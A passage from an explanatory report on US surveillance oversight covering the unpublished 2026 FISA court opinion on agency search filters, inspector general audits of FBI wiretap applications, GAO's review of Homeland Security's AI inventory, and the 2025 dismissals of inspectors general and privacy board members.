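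The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), drawing on newspaper reports, describes a second, similar FBI filter that agents used without the required safeguards and "seemingly with DOJ's blessing". It adds that the NSA and CIA reportedly had similar tools. If so, their published search counts are incomplete too. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported in 2026 that the number of Americans' identifiers used in searches at the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center had stayed fairly steady, but that number would leave out anyone analysts picked from a filter.

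If the reports are right that the Justice Department approved the tool, this failure differs from the first. In 2024 NSD had not known about the filter. This time the department's lawyers apparently knew about the tool and thought it lawful, and a judge disagreed. The court's additional review was valuable because the court doesn't have to accept NSD's view of the law. But the judge could rule on the tools only because someone had brought them to the court's attention, and the published accounts don't identify who did.

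Accounts also differ on how serious the problem was. The talking points refer to technical capabilities that "could present deficiencies". Senator Ron Wyden, who has read the opinion, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights (Wyden, 2026). He put the details in a classified letter that other senators could read in a secure office, but the public cannot judge between the two descriptions.

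### The unpublished opinion

The opinion would have been most useful to the public in the spring of 2026, when Congress had to decide whether to renew Section 702. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it within 15 days, in a letter that Wyden's Senate office quotes, but the request had no legal force. The American Prospect (2026) reported that Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, had objected when Wyden tried to add a release requirement to a short extension of the law. The administration did not publish the opinion by the requested date, 15 May.

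Outsiders also had trouble getting other records. The day before a vote planned for April, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the FBI was delaying the release of documents about its violations.

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June, according to Techdirt's *backdoor searches*. The surveillance can continue because the court's approval lasts until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms*. The secret opinion that criticises the agencies' tools is part of the ruling that granted this approval.

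The government's 180-day period to review the opinion for release ended on 13 September. Later that month, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the opinion had not been published. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded an explanation and the names of the officials responsible, according to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), a summary of a WIRED story. Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

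The privacy group EPIC sued for the 2026 opinion on 24 November, 252 days after the court issued it. Earlier opinions have sometimes taken as long to come out. ODNI (2025) released the March 2025 opinion, which describes the FBI's first filter, after 178 days, but the September 2024 opinion took 227 days and the 2018 ruling against the FBI took almost a year. Parts of the 2026 opinion may well need redacting, since it describes how the agencies' software works. But the government has already published a description of the FBI's first filter, including its drop-down menu, so it could presumably publish at least as much about the others before Congress votes again.

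## Inspectors general and the audit of secret programmes in the United States

The Justice Department's inspector general relied on another division's checks for the October 2025 report on the FBI's searches. A few years earlier, the inspector general's office had done its own checks on another FBI power, secret wiretaps. Its auditors visited eight field offices, compared 29 wiretap applications with the files behind them, and found faults in all 29. They were checking ordinary documents, not AI, but a judge who approved surveillance because of a model's output would depend on similar written claims, which auditors could check in the same way.

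Inspectors general can do this work only if they are free to report findings that embarrass their own departments. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 of them at once.

### How an inspector general works

Congress created most inspector general posts from 1978 onwards, after Watergate, mainly to find fraud and waste. By 2012, more than 50 federal agencies had one (Sinnar, 2012, *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*). The CIA's inspector general has similar powers under a separate law. The president chooses these officials and the Senate confirms them.

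To find out how a model scores travellers, Homeland Security's inspector general can read the department's records, including classified ones, and question the staff who use the model. The inspector general's auditors can also see material that the government would withhold from a court as a state secret. If a contractor built the model, the inspector general can subpoena the contractor's documents. Testimony is harder to get. In 2012, Sinnar asked Congress to let inspectors general subpoena former officials, who could otherwise avoid questions by leaving the government.

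The inspector general reports serious problems to the head of the department and directly to Congress, but can't order anyone to fix them. Sinnar sees an advantage in this, because officials who can't enforce their recommendations are freer to make harsh ones.

The head of a national security agency can halt an audit on security grounds, but has to tell Congress. The president can remove an inspector general for any reason, but by 2025 the law required 30 days' notice to Congress and an explanation specific to the case.

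### Seventeen errors about one man

In 2016 and 2017 the FBI applied four times to the surveillance court for permission to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign official. The court hears only the government's side, and the target almost never gets to challenge the order later. FBI policy therefore requires every factual statement in an application to be "scrupulously accurate".

The inspector general, Michael E. Horowitz (not the Michael Horowitz who worked on Biden's AI policies), published a review of the four applications in December 2019. It found 17 significant errors and omissions, as Horowitz (2023) told Congress in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*. Seven were in the first application, and the other ten arose in the renewals.

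Several layers of FBI supervisors and lawyers approve an application before the department's National Security Division (NSD) drafts it and a judge reads it. These reviewers missed the errors mainly because the FBI's investigators had not given NSD all the relevant information. Another lawyer reading the same incomplete account would have helped little.

The applications overstated the reliability of one source, Christopher Steele. FBI rules required the investigators to get the description of Steele approved by the agent who handled him, but they did not. The agent later told the inspector general's office that he would not have approved it. The inspector general discovered this by reading the FBI's files and asking the agent, which the court had not done. The review came out about three years after the first application.

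### Twenty-nine other applications

The office then examined whether the Page case was unusual. Since 2001, FBI agents have had to keep a "Woods File" for each application, containing a document to support every fact in the application. The FBI introduced these files after the surveillance court complained about errors in 75 applications.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) sampled 29 of the 3,399 applications concerning Americans from fiscal years 2015 to 2019. The FBI couldn't find the original file for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found facts that seemed wrong or lacked proper support, about 20 per application on average and about 65 in the worst one.

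The auditors published these early results in March 2020, and the court ordered the department to investigate. FBI lawyers reviewed all 29 applications again. The department eventually reported 209 errors to the court, including 47 that were not in the auditors' notes. The auditors also counted 209 other statements that lacked adequate support in the files, although the FBI later found the evidence elsewhere. A wider search of more than 7,000 applications found at least 183 missing or incomplete files, including the original four.

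A sample of 29 is less than 1% of the total, but it is large enough to reveal a very common fault. If 90% of all applications had faults, the chance that 29 random ones would all have them is

0.9^29 ≈ 5%.

The auditors chose the 29 applications, from eight offices, by judgement rather than at random, and found the fault in all of them. In a random sample, that result would mean the true share was probably above 90%. Because the auditors used judgement, this estimate is less certain, but it seems unlikely that any choice of eight offices would have produced this result if the fault were rare.

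The audit was narrower than the Page review because the auditors checked whether the file supported what an application said, but didn't look for relevant facts that agents had left out. They showed that careless fact-checking was widespread, but could not show whether agents in other cases had also withheld information that favoured the target. NSD began checking a sample of applications for such omissions in May 2020.

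### How many errors were material

The department classed four of the 209 errors as "material", meaning capable of influencing the judge's decision. It concluded that none of the 209 affected whether the court had sufficient grounds to approve the surveillance.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 4 | Left out that a target had praised an organisation in order to provoke the police |
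| Differs from the source document | 93 | Named the wrong country for a target's trip |
| Wrong date | 42 | November 2015 instead of July 2015 |
| Typing error | 38 | "will be ready" instead of "I'll be ready" |
| No supporting document | 17 | Said that information came from a target's relative |
| Wrong source named | 15 | Credited social media instead of an informant |

The FBI had a reasonable point about proportion. It counted about 2,651 facts in the first 14 applications it reviewed, and flagged 64 of them, or 2.4%. An average application had about 189 facts. If errors fall independently at that rate, the chance that an application contains none is

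0.976^189 ≈ 1%.

The FBI could therefore get almost every fact right and still send the court hardly any fully accurate applications.

The inspector general's office did not decide which errors were material, but it objected to how the FBI described those it called non-material. In July 2020 the FBI told the press that there were about 201 such errors, and gave misspelled words and slightly wrong dates as examples. The auditors pointed out that 124 of the 201 were neither typing errors nor wrong dates. One of the 124 was the wrong country shown in the table. The application said the target had returned from the country that worried counterintelligence officers, but the file named a country on a different continent. Other evidence may have justified the surveillance anyway, but the error would presumably matter to a judge deciding whether the target worked for a foreign power.

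The Justice Department files the surveillance applications and also decides which of its errors in them are material. Before the audit, 34 internal reviews had found about 390 problems and classed none as material. The department's National Security Division (NSD) was supposed to decide this with the FBI, but NSD officials said the FBI had never asked them to. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes a later audit by the inspector general, which found that the FBI had treated facts as material only if they would decide the outcome, not if they could merely influence it. The disagreement over this standard delayed reports to the court. An agency that had to report only the "serious" errors of an AI system could similarly avoid reporting errors by defining "serious" narrowly.

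The FBI began more than 40 corrective measures, including new forms and training. In August 2020 the attorney general separately directed it to create an internal audit office. NSD planned to stop telling field offices in advance which applications it would inspect. But in April 2023 Horowitz still wanted proof that supervisors did more than sign a form to confirm they had checked the file. The FBI had also told the court that it had accounted for every Woods File, without saying how many it had needed to rebuild.

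### What these reviews correct and what they leave alone

Shirin Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford, studied five inspector general reviews of counterterrorism work after the attacks of September 2001. Her full study, *Protecting Rights from Within?* (2013), found that the reviews varied widely in independence and rigour. The table uses the three reviews whose results she describes most fully in her 2012 summary.

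| Review | What changed | What didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of hundreds of immigrants (Justice, 2003) | The government adopted most of the proposed procedures, and the report helped some detainees win a settlement | The power to detain immigrants |
| CIA interrogations (CIA, 2004) | Government lawyers temporarily withdrew their approval of coercive methods | New leadership approved harsh methods again |
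| FBI "exigent letters" (Justice, 2007) | The FBI banned the letters | The FBI claimed a new legal basis for asking companies for phone records |

The FBI's exigent letters are the best argument for inspectors general. The FBI obtained phone records hundreds of times by falsely telling companies in these letters that it had already requested subpoenas. The people whose records it took didn't know and could not have sued. Agents began using the letters much less as soon as they knew the inspector general was investigating, before any report came out.

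Inspectors general can also criticise conduct that is harmful but not clearly illegal, as New Zealand's did when he called the GCSB's secrecy "improper". In the detention review, the Justice Department's inspector general condemned policies whose legality the courts had not yet settled.

But the reviews Sinnar studied avoided constitutional questions and generally didn't recommend punishing senior officials. Agencies fixed their procedures and mostly kept their powers. Sinnar thinks this is partly because inspectors general need politicians to act on their reports, and politicians gain little by defending immigrants, foreigners or Muslims. An agency can also retaliate against its inspector general. In 2007 the CIA investigated its inspector general's office, which was still looking into the abuse of detainees, and then appointed an ombudsman to hear complaints about the inspector general.

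Some reports remain secret for years. In September 2021 the National Security Agency's inspector general reported that analysts had searched for Americans' data without the required approval, and that the agency had not finished a system to prevent such searches. The searches dated from early 2019, but the public learned of the findings only after a freedom of information lawsuit, which POGO's *Declassified Report Reveals NSA Broke Surveillance Rules* describes. The inspector general made 13 recommendations, which the agency seems to have carried out. The released version hides the number of improper searches.

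### Checking the list and testing the system

Published checks of Homeland Security's AI have focused on the department's inventory. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the inventory's only two cybersecurity entries, and officials told it that one wasn't AI. The department reviewed entries before publishing them but never confirmed that they described AI.

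The remaining system looks for personal information in reports of cyber threats, so that the department doesn't share it unnecessarily. GAO found that the department fully met four of 11 recommended practices for managing the system and partly met five. The department had not documented where the data used to develop the system came from, or assessed whether that data was reliable.

GAO worked from documents and interviews instead of running the system on test data. But its audit led the department's cybersecurity agency to begin measuring how often the system wrongly flags text as personal information and, in January 2025, to assess the reliability of its data. GAO has closed all eight of its recommendations.

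One of those recommendations was for Homeland Security to verify the accuracy of what its agencies submit to the inventory, and the department issued new guidance for this in October 2024. The department can use this check to remove systems that aren't AI, but not to find uses that agencies never submit, like the 66 that its inspector general found missing.

An inspector general could test a system's output with a method like the wiretap audit's. Auditors could pick 400 travellers at random from those a model had flagged and trace each flag back to the evidence. If 20 flags proved wrong, the error rate would be about 5%, give or take two percentage points. Dangerous travellers whom the model had wrongly cleared would be much harder to find, because they would be among a far larger number of harmless people. The inspector general's current audit of biometric data, which could cover Mobile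 Fortify, may not include such a test.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, by CBS News's count, in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". Their agencies then shut them out of their buildings and computer networks. Eight of them sued, including those of the Defense and State departments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. They argued that Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice or the specific reasons that the law requires.

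Judge Ana Reyes agreed in September 2025 that Trump had broken the law, which she called "obvious". But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general, because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again a month later, and she did not consider the loss of 30 days in office an irreparable harm. Government Executive (2025) reports that she postponed a decision on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in a related case. That ruling came in June 2026, and in July Reyes told both sides to prepare for motions that could settle the rest of the lawsuit.

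The dismissals did not end all auditing of security agencies. The Justice Department's inspector general still published its report on FBI searches, and Homeland Security's opened its biometric audit a year later. It is impossible to know how many other audits the dismissals prevented. Sinnar had warned in 2012 that long vacancies leave offices to acting inspectors general, who may have less authority and less reason to take on a difficult investigation. By May 2025 Trump had nominated replacements at four of the eight agencies in the lawsuit, but not at Defense or State. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a group of oversight nominees, several of whom will lead agencies that the administration has cut or weakened (Newhouse, 2026, *Key oversight and federal workforce nominees confirmed by Senate*).

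### The privacy board loses its quorum

In the same month, Trump dismissed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and advises the president and Congress. That left only one member, a Republican, on the five-seat board, too few for a quorum, according to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025).

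The board could question whole programmes as well as individual breaches. In 2023 it complained that the FBI had given little justification for the value of almost five million searches. Sinnar (2015), in *Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive*, argues that the board had overcome years of presidential neglect by using the controversy over Edward Snowden's leaks. Since the dismissals, its staff have still published the April 2026 paper on FBI searches.

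Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, won their case in May 2025. Judge Reggie Walton held that if the president could remove members at will, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) then suspended Walton's order while the government appealed, so the two did not get their seats back. The case was apparently still undecided in November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to protect the board.

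### The case for removal powers

The administration's main argument is that the Constitution gives executive power to one elected president, who must be able to dismiss the officials who use it. Otherwise voters would hold the president responsible for people the president can't control. The White House made this argument after Walton's ruling, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The White House also called the inspectors general "rogue, partisan bureaucrats".

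The Supreme Court largely accepted the constitutional argument on 29 June 2026, ruling six to three that Congress can't stop a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the majority considered removal part of executive power itself. The dissenting judges objected that the Constitution has no provision on removing officials and that the early evidence is mixed.

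The ruling doesn't clearly settle either of the watchdogs' cases. The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules and sues companies, while the privacy board only reviews and advises, so its members can argue that they hold little executive power. But the Justice Department argues that Congress never clearly limited the president's power to remove them, as MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports. If the judges agree, they can rule against the members without deciding the constitutional question.

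The law on inspectors general restricts the president much less than the law the Supreme Court struck down. It lets the president remove an inspector general for any reason, and only requires a 30-day wait and an explanation to Congress. That would give Congress a month to ask which audits were under way and to secure the evidence. Such a delay seems unlikely to prevent a president from controlling the executive branch, although a president who believed an inspector general was leaking secrets would have a stronger case for acting at once.
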